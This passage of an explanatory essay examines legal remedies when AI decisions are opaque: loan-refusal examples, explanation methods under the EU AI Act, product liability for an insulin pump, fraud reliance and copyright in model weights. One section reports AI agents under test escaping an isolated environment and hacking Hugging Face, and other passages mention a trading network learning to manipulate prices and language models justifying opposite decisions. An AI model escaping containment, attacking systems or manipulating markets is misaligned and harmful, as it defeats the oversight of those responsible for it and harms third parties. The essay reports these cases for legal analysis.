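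Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict between an explanation and common sense shows at most that there is an error in some case similar to the applicant's. A counterfactual or an anchor can show that the model decides such a case wrongly. LIME can show only that an estimate for such a case is inaccurate, which may not affect any decision. Even these conclusions assume that common sense is right, and it sometimes isn't. For example, a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old has the legal capacity to take out the loan.

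### Evidence that can reverse a refusal

The same framework identifies three better grounds for reversal. One is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree, because the disagreement sets a minimum on the probability of a wrong answer. The other two are that the data were incorrect and that the model did not use relevant evidence.

To challenge the refusal because her data were wrong, the applicant must know what the bank recorded and what the network would have predicted from the correct values. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to submit a limited number of alternative inputs. Suppose the bank entered her debts as $18,000 instead of $8,000. Correcting them switches off the first neuron, which lowers her total from 1.35 to 0.45 and her risk from 0.794 to 0.61, so the bank would still refuse her. If the missed payments also turn out to belong to someone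 with the same name, her total falls to −0.45 and her risk to 0.39, and the network would approve her. The bank could then defend the refusal only by disputing her corrections or its own network's prediction.

Even if all her data are correct, she might have evidence that the network could not use. Suppose she missed the payments while she was in hospital and has since paid them. A risk of 0.794 means that, of 1,000 people with the same recorded facts, 794 would default and 206 would repay. If 8% of the defaulters and 40% of the repayers could show a similar excuse, the people with such an excuse would include about 64 defaulters and 82 repayers. Her risk given the new evidence is therefore 64 out of 146, or 44%, and the bank should approve her.

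Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a lender making the best possible use of additional evidence will not make more wrong decisions on average. But nobody is likely to know the 8% and 40% figures. The applicant would have to persuade a loan officer that the excuse matters, and the officer would need the authority to depart from the score.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to such evidence. They say the applicant's right to give her point of view should cover facts the network left out, and her right to an explanation could include trying other inputs. Both readings seem reasonable. It is less certain that a court would order a bank to train a hundred more networks, although the GDPR's preamble calls for measures to minimise the risk of errors. They accept that this could be costly and expose trade secrets, but doubt that a lender should automate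 decisions if it cannot support a challenge.

Their framework deliberately leaves out ethical objections to accurate predictions. If people from the applicant's district default more often, the network's use of her district might not be an error by the bank's standards, but it could still be illegal discrimination. A feature score that shows the network used her district can therefore help her lawyer, even if it does not show that the network misjudged her risk.

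### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability and brevity. They then decided which properties each part of the AI Act requires and combined the relevant ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

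SHAP scored highest, at 0.80, for Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation. Anchors scored 0.68, and LIME scores 0.40 by the same formula. SHAP also scored highest for the technical documentation developers must prepare and for the information they must give to deployers.

The ratings are much less precise than these figures suggest. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues revised them after consulting the literature. They checked that moderate changes to the weight of each legal requirement left the rankings the same, but did not report a similar check of the ratings. SHAP has the maximum rating of 5 both for including only the features that matter and for leaving none of them out. If both ratings were 3, its score for Article 86 would fall to 0.67, just below that of Anchors. A lower rating would be easy to defend, given how SHAP performed in the tests by Bilodeau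 and colleagues.

Averaging also lets a method make up for a serious weakness. Anchors gets the lowest possible rating for stability but ranks second because its explanations are short. A court is unlikely to excuse an unstable explanation because it is short. Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores do not prove compliance. The scores are best used to decide which methods to test on a particular network.

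In an earlier review of European law, Benjamin Fresz, Eva Dubovitskaya, Marco Huber and others (2024) found that different laws require explanations to have different properties, and that existing methods do not fully provide them. They were particularly concerned about faithfulness and the lack of estimates of how far to trust an explanation.

### Explanation cards

A bank could supply some of this missing information with each explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a short text that tells the recipient which conclusions are safe to draw. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old applicant and suggests that she increase her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she reapplies, and her income may also have changed. She cannot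 tell from the counterfactual alone whether the bank would then approve her.

Their sample card, based on old German loan data, advises an applicant without savings to save 100 marks. According to the card, any larger amount will also work, provided that the applicant does not open a current account. Changes in housing or other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The card is much more useful than the bare counterfactual, especially because few people would guess that opening a current account matters.

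The cards also address the problem that explanations of complex networks can be uninformative. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with a region in which it remains valid. Each card gives the size of this region, so the applicant can see whether it is too small to be useful. The card also makes the bank responsible for stating what follows from the explanation, and an authority with access to the network could check those statements.

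The sample card describes a decision tree, whose regions are easy to read off. For its neural network, the bank would have to prove that no application in the region leads to a refusal, or admit that it had tested only a sample. A card also goes out of date when the bank retrains the network. The card for SHAP is harder to understand than the one for counterfactuals, and Günther and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether either kind prevents misunderstandings. The cards could still help with the AI Act, since a developer could supply the analysis for the bank to use in writing its own explanations.

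### Simple models, justifications and audits

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An interpretable model would remove the problem of faithfulness, because the bank could show the applicant the rule it had used. The main drawback would be any loss of accuracy, which may be small for loans, judging by how well the simpler models did in Selbæk and Hammer's tests.

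The German data illustrate the same point, though less strongly. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a tree with at most three levels of questions, which classified 73% of test applicants correctly. A tree with up to sixteen levels classified 68% correctly. Approving everyone would have been more accurate than the larger tree, since 70% of the applicants were good risks. The researchers left the larger tree free to overfit, so this was not a fair test of simple against complex models in general. But it would be reasonable to require a bank to try a simple model first and show what the bank would lose by using it.

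A simple model can still receive false data, ignore an applicant's stay in hospital or use her district as a substitute for her birthplace. Equally accurate simple models can also disagree. These problems would be easier to find, but the applicant would still need a way to challenge the result.

Górski wants the bank to justify its refusal as well as explain it, and compares the bank to a judge who relies on an expert witness. Polish judges rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but they cannot justify a judgment merely by saying that the expert decided the matter. Likewise, a loan officer should not be able to refuse someone merely because of a score. A justification would help the applicant because she could dispute each step of the bank's argument.

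However, a justification written afterwards may have nothing to do with why the bank refused her. Górski suggests that language models could help write justifications, supported by rules written by experts. Veldanda's experiment, in which models readily explained opposite decisions in the same case, shows why this is risky. A justification would also not satisfy the American duty to give the actual reasons, or the European duty to describe the principles "actually applied". Górski's broad reading of the right to explanation, which includes both a technical explanation and a justification, is therefore better than replacing one with the other.

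Audits can find problems that no individual explanation would reveal. An auditor can compare thousands of decisions, change applicants' birthplaces in the data, or retrain the network without suspect records. But even if an audit shows that the network is fair on average, an applicant's debts may be recorded incorrectly, so she also needs someone to review her case. The reviewer must have something to check the score against. Górski recalls the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which opaque risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families and officials deferred to the computer.

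### Does computability theory rule out transparency?

All these remedies depend on computers being able to meet the legal requirements. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, argue that in some settings digital computers may be unable to satisfy requirements such as transparency and the right to explanation. Their main result concerns programs that sort inputs into classes, when the inputs can be any real numbers and no gap separates the classes.

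Suppose a bank approves incomes of $30,000 or more, and a program reads an applicant's income one digit at a time. If it has read 29,999.999 so far, the income is exactly $30,000 if the nines continue forever and less if a smaller digit follows. However many nines it reads, the program can't tell which is true. So no such program can guarantee the right answer for every input.

This difficulty does not affect the applicant's bank, because it records amounts in whole cents and within fixed limits, so there are only finitely many possible inputs. Boche and colleagues prove that the difficulty disappears in that case, since a program could store the right answer for each input. They add that no general procedure can determine for which inputs the version with rounded inputs matches the original problem. That could matter for measurements of a continuous physical process, but not for a loan,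 which does not depend on fractions of a cent.

The theorem is also about guaranteeing correct answers, not explaining them. The $30,000 rule fails the test, yet anyone can understand it. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of trustworthiness is strict and that others are easier to put into practice. Their result does not excuse a bank from giving an explanation.

### Are human decisions any more transparent?

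A bank could correctly reply that it cannot fully explain a loan officer's decision either, and the reasons people give may not be the ones that led to their decisions. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* notes that judges are prone to cognitive and social biases, and that some people cite this as a reason to use AI in court. Górski points out that nobody expects a judge to describe which neurons fired. It would be unreasonable to forbid a network merely because nobody can describe every step it computes.

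But the comparison does not support lower standards for networks. United States law already requires accurate reasons when a loan officer refuses an applicant. A network's reasons are also easier to test, because the bank can run it again, changing only the applicant's birthplace. A loan officer who has met the applicant cannot assess her afresh as though she had been born elsewhere. It therefore seems fair to expect a bank that uses a network to do more checking, especially since the same fault could affect every applicant.

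Loan officers can consider evidence nobody planned for, such as the applicant's hospital records, and can answer questions about their reasons, though the answers may be wrong. If the bank replaces them with a network, it should keep someone who can do both.

### When an explanation discourages an appeal

An explanation may also affect whether people challenge a decision. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

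Participants' intention to appeal averaged 5.26 on a seven-point scale without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked and 4.33 with an explanation of the recommendation. Explanations also raised their confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22. Much of the explanations' effect on trust was linked to participants feeling that the court had treated them with respect.

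These were imagined court cases, so real loan applicants might react differently, and people who say they intend to appeal may not do so. Better evidence is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system had affected the people whose cases they dealt with.

If explanations reduce appeals, this is good when they help people see that a decision was right. But participants could not check an imaginary AI, so their trust cannot have come from verifying the explanations. An unfaithful explanation might reassure people just as well. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 people, and 50 would appeal if it gave no reasons. If a plausible but false letter reduces that number to 40, ten people lose the chance to have their refusal reversed.

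*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two purposes of letting people contest decisions, correcting errors and respecting people's dignity. A false explanation defeats the first purpose, and it is hard to see how it could serve the second, even if the recipient feels respected. Regulators should therefore not judge explanations by how much people trust them or how few complain. They could instead give volunteers fictional refusals, some containing a mistake, and measure whether an explanation makes people more likely to challenge the mistaken refusals and less likely to challenge the others.

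## Proving fault and causation when the mechanism is unknown

A person seeking compensation for harm caused by an AI system usually has to prove that somebody was at fault or that a product was defective, and that the fault or defect caused the harm. Most of the evidence is about what the system did and what people knew about it, so claimants can often win without knowing how the network works internally, though some types of claim are harder than others.

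### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In a product liability claim, the claimant must show a defect instead of carelessness. A fraud claim requires a false statement that the victim relied on, and some discrimination claims require intent.

| What the claimant must prove | Useful evidence | Is the mechanism needed? |
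|---|---|---|
| The system's output led to the harm | Logs, and the rule for acting on the output | No |
| A certain fact changed the output | Runs in which only that fact changes | Usually not |
| The product was defective | Test results, accident rates, safety rules | Usually not |
| The company was careless | Its tests, warnings and precautions | No |
| Somebody intended the result | Instructions, messages, design decisions | No |
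| The system relied on a false statement | Design documents, and runs without the statement | Rarely |

Showing that a system caused some harm is much easier than showing which feature of the system caused it. The refused applicant can prove that the network's score led to her refusal by using two records, the score of 0.794 and the bank's rule of refusing everyone above 0.5. If she claims that the bank discriminated against her, she may also have to prove that the network's use of her district made a difference.

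Under the usual legal test, a factor caused the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. This gives an absurd result in the earlier example, where any two of three neurons were enough for a refusal. Without any one factor, the other two would still have led to the refusal, so by this test neither the applicant's district, nor her debts, nor her missed payments caused it.

Courts sometimes relax the but-for test, for instance when two fires merge and either would have destroyed the house alone. Under a looser version, the applicant's district counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of facts that was enough for a refusal. Her district meets this test because it was enough when combined with her debts, and her debts alone were not. An expert can establish this by running the network eight times, once for each combination of the neurons' usual triggers being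 present or absent. The mechanism would matter more if nobody had suspected her district, since examining the network's internals might be the only way to discover what to test.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes a manufacturer pay for harm from its defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. It covers products that companies first put on the EU market or into service after 8 December 2026, and the previous directive, from 1985, still covers older ones.

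A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways.

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form.

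Second, the court must sometimes presume what the claimant would otherwise have to prove. It must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use

If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but proving them would be excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity. In the preamble, the European Union gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. The claimant has to argue that the difficulty exists but does not have to prove it or explain what makes the system hard to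 understand.

None of this helps the refused applicant, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination.

### An insulin pump that gives too much

Suppose a man with diabetes buys an insulin pump in 2027. A neural network in the pump sets each dose from his blood sugar readings. One night, shortly after a software update, the pump gives him 6 units. His blood sugar falls, and he faints and breaks his wrist. The manufacturer cannot explain why the network set the dose at 6 units, and suggests that he fainted because he had exercised hard that evening.

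The man shows the court the dose on the pump's display and the blood sugar reading from the hospital. This makes his claim plausible, so the court orders the manufacturer to disclose its logs, test results and earlier versions of the software. His expert finds that the version before the update would have given him 2 units for the same readings. The manufacturer's records also show that the rate of dangerous drops in blood sugar increased from 10 to 30 per 100,000 nights after the update.

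If nothing else changed, the share of these episodes that would not have happened without the update is

(30 − 10) / 30 = 67%

This assumes that the update did not prevent some episodes while causing others. It is also an average, so the expert's comparison of the two versions is better evidence about this particular man.

A probability of 67% might not be enough in a country whose courts normally require a high degree of probability. But if the court accepts that full proof would be excessively difficult, the man only needs to show that a defect and a causal link were "likely", and he would have a good argument that they were. The directive does not set a percentage for "likely".

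Showing that the old version was better is still not enough, because under the directive a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. He could add a doctor's evidence that 6 units was dangerous for anyone with his readings. If he succeeds, other patients may benefit too, since every copy of a software version should have the same fault and a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective.

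### How the manufacturer can reply

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. If the log showed that the man had injected himself with 8 units an hour earlier, the manufacturer could argue that he would have fainted whatever the pump did. It could also show that the dose was within medical guidelines, or that the proof was not excessively difficult. If both the defect and the man's fault contributed to the accident, the court could reduce his compensation.

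Replying that nobody knows why the network chose 6 units would not be enough, because that is not evidence that the dose was safe or that something else made him faint. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

The manufacturer might instead argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. The directive allows this defence, but the test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the manufacturer knew. The defence also depends on whether the defect could be discovered, and discovering a defect is easier than explaining it. If the manufacturer could have found the overdoses by running the update on old readings from other patients, the defence should fail. EU countries may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for certain products.

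Manufacturers can also usually escape liability for defects that arose after they sold the product. That defence does not cover defects caused by software or updates they control, so it would not help them here.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes the common rules it would have set on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so the refused applicant must rely mostly on national rules of evidence. The GDPR lets her claim compensation if the bank violated it, and the bank can escape liability only by proving that it was not responsible in any way. She would still have to show that the violation caused her a loss.

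### Foreseeability and California's case against OpenAI

Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have done about risks it could foresee. The kind of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but not exactly how it happens. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case, workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The workers' employer was liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even though the explosion was not.

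Some American courts also use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is careless for not taking a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Suppose testing the pump's update would have cost €200,000, and there was a 5% chance of a fault that would do €10 million of harm. The expected harm was €500,000, so the manufacturer should have tested the update. This calculation doesn't require understanding the network, though the probability may be hard to estimate.

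A current dispute about foreseeability is about a July 2026 attack in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

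California's allegations are about what OpenAI knew and did. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Bonta accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped before the attack. He also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If Bonta can prove these claims, he will have strong evidence of foreseeability without having to explain why any agent attacked.

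However, California is not suing OpenAI for negligence. It claims that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about safety. The state wants civil penalties and, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an order that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Florida did include negligence and strict liability in a suit against OpenAI in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), but that case is about ChatGPT's dangers to its users.

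OpenAI replies that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This argument might help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also makes it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

### Does opacity defeat tests of intent?

Courts usually infer what people intended from their actions, their documents and the reasons they gave. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued that this method fails when an opaque system makes the decisions. Suppose a firm tells a trading network to maximise profit, and the network learns to manipulate prices. Perhaps nobody at the firm intended this, and an expert can't find an intention by inspecting the weights. Bathaee saw a similar problem with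 causation, since tests based on foreseeability depend on people being able to predict roughly what their systems will do.

Bathaee favored a sliding scale, in which the claimant should have to prove less the more opaque or autonomous the system is. If people closely supervise a transparent system, the usual tests of intent and causation apply. He did not want to make companies liable for all harm regardless of fault, or to impose detailed transparency standards, because he thought either could stifle innovation and keep small firms out of the market.

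One reply is that courts should examine the intentions of the people who built and used the system. If a trading firm's managers noticed in March that their system was manipulating the market and let it continue until December, their messages could show that they wanted this. Another is to rely less on intent, as Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024. They argued that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and hold the people responsible for them to objective standards such as reasonable care.

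These replies work well for negligence and product liability, which do not normally require intent, but less well where the law requires a particular purpose, as Regulation B now does when a neutral criterion acts as a substitute for birthplace. A bank that never tested its network for such substitutes would be safer from liability than one that found one and did nothing. Bathaee's argument is strongest here, and his sliding scale would at least stop the first bank from benefiting from its ignorance.

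### Can an automated system rely on a lie?

Fraud raises a related problem, because the victim must have relied on a false statement, and a machine does not believe anything. *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), a judgment of the Commercial Court in London, explains how a court can deal with this.

Denmark's tax authority paid about £1.4 billion on 4,170 invalid claims for dividend tax refunds. It sued the traders behind the claims, alleging that the paperwork falsely stated who owned the shares and what they had received. The authority did not use AI. A clerk checked about 80 applications a day for the right documents and entered the details into a computer system, without having to think about what the documents meant.

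The judge, Andrew Baker, accepted that reliance can occur through a machine or an unthinking clerk. Suppose an online form has a box that applicants tick to confirm a fact, and the software rejects anyone who leaves it blank. If the designers required the tick because they wanted applicants to confirm that fact, a false tick induces the acceptance, even though nobody reads the form. The judge called this "systemic reliance". It depends on what the designers intended, so a court can look for evidence of that in their documents and testimony.

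The Danish authority lost because the evidence showed that it had not relied on the statements it claimed had misled it. Its staff knew that the applications did not contain those statements, and it paid anyway. The clerk ignored the covering letters. English law presumes that a fraudulent statement influenced its victim, and this presumption is very hard to rebut, but the judge found that the evidence clearly rebutted it. He also found that nobody had made most of the alleged statements.

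The Commercial Court's *Press Summary* (2025) says that a fraudster cannot escape liability by arguing that the victim should have spotted the fraud. The authority's controls were extremely weak, but it lost because no false statement had influenced it. The law firm Dechert therefore goes too far in *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) when it concludes that an inadequate automated system will defeat a claim of this kind. Dechert reports that the Court of Appeal will hear the authority's appeal in March 2027.

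The same approach could work for a neural network. Suppose a borrower lies about his income, gets a loan from a bank and does not repay it. The network learned from past borrowers how to use income, so no programmer wrote a rule for it. But the bank can show that it asked for his income because it expected a true answer and wanted the network to use it.

The bank must also show that the lie affected its decision. The judge distinguished what would have happened without the statement from what would have happened if the victim had known the truth. The bank should therefore test an application with no income on it, as well as one with the borrower's real income. If its software rejects incomplete forms, the lie clearly mattered. If the software substitutes an average income and calculates a risk of 0.48, the bank would have approved him anyway, and its claim may fail.

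### Do a network's weights contain copies?

In two copyright cases in November 2025, courts in Munich and London had to decide what a network's weights contain, which sounds like a question about the mechanism. The courts reached different answers.

The music rights organisation GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. It argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, since simple questions to the chatbot produced large parts of them word for word. The court essentially upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). It found that both the model and its outputs infringed copyright, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*.

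The model's output was enough to show that it had stored the lyrics, so nobody had to locate them among the weights. Suppose a model that had never seen a song could still guess each next word correctly half the time, which is a generous assumption. Its chance of getting 50 words in a row right would be 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. If a model does this in response to a simple question, it must have stored the words in some form.

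Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's pictures. The High Court held that the model was not an "infringing copy". Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* explains that training on the pictures had altered the model's weights, but the weights contained learned patterns and features, not the pictures themselves.

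The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Getty argued that, under British law, an infringing copy need not contain a copy of the original work. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* points out that Getty did not argue that the model contained copies of its pictures. GEMA had evidence of nearly verbatim text and built its case on memorisation. One network could well memorise a few works and learn only general patterns from millions of others, so a court should not expect the same answer for every work or every model.

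Both cases went to appeal. Hogan Lovells' case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists OpenAI's appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to present its case to the Court of Appeal. The EU's highest court may also affect the outcome in Germany. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to that court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini model's answers infringe copyright.

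According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court recognised that developers cannot easily remove training data from a finished model, but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringement. OpenAI might comply by blocking certain outputs, without finding out which weights store the song lyrics.

### Records that can stand in for an explanation

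In most of these examples, the evidence comes from records and from tests that the records make possible:

| Record | What it can help to prove | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of inputs and outputs | Which data the system used, and what it returned | Whoever runs the system |
| Copy of the exact version | What other inputs would have produced | Developer, sometimes the deployer |
| Training data, settings and seed | Whether false records or chance changed the result | Developer |
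| Test results and complaints | What the company knew about the risks | Both |
| Cut-offs and instructions to staff | How an output became a decision | Deployer |

The applicant most needs the log and the exact version of the network, because an expert can use them to run the network again with one fact changed. A version number is not enough if the bank has overwritten the old weights. Training records matter if she suspects the network was trained on false data, and replaying part of the training can show whether those records are genuine.

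A claim can fail because records are missing. Getty also claimed at first that Stability AI had infringed its copyright by copying pictures during training, but it had to show that some of the copying took place in the United Kingdom. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* reports that the complicated training process and Stability AI's limited records made it hard to reconstruct where the copying happened. Getty had also failed to follow up new leads properly, so it could not ask the judge to hold the gaps in the records against Stability AI. It dropped the claim during the trial.

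The EU's product liability directive deals with only some gaps of this kind. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence it has, and even to compile new documents from that evidence, but not to hand over records it never made. However, if the law required the product to be able to log its operation and the product lacked that ability, the court must presume a defect.

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and developers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For credit scoring, these duties start in December 2027. People injured by a product generally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so the logs could be deleted before they sue. A claimant should therefore ask the company as soon as possible to preserve its logs.

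Colorado's new law on automated decisions requires developers and deployers to keep, for at least three years, the records reasonably necessary to show compliance with it. These may include version numbers and lists of changes, but the law does not expressly require a bank to keep a working copy of the network that rejected an applicant.

### Dividing fault between developer and deployer

If a bank bought its network from a software company, each may blame the other. In lawsuits under Colorado's existing laws against discrimination, the state's new law requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed to the violation. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. A bank that builds a network solely for its own use does not count as a developer,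 so it has nobody to share the fault with.

The law voids any term in which one of the two companies agrees in advance to cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts. Under the same law, using an automated system is no defence to discrimination.

The EU's product liability directive is better for claimants in one respect: they can recover all of their damages from any company liable for the same damage. That company can then try to recover part of the money from the others. Colorado's law does not create this kind of shared liability, though existing law may allow it. Suppose a court awards $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault and the deployer 30%. If the developer is bankrupt and no other rule applies, the claimant gets only $30,000. Under the European rule, the claimant could collect the full $100,000 from any liable company that can still pay.

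A court can often divide fault by testing the parts of the system separately. Suppose the developer delivered a network that would have given the applicant a risk of 0.45, and the bank then trained it further on its own loan records, which raised the figure to 0.794. The bank's training made the difference, so most of the fault is probably the bank's. If the original network would already have given her 0.79, the developer's share should be larger, though the bank may still have been careless not to test what it bought. Either way, the expert would need a copy of the network as the developer delivered it, which the bank may not have kept.
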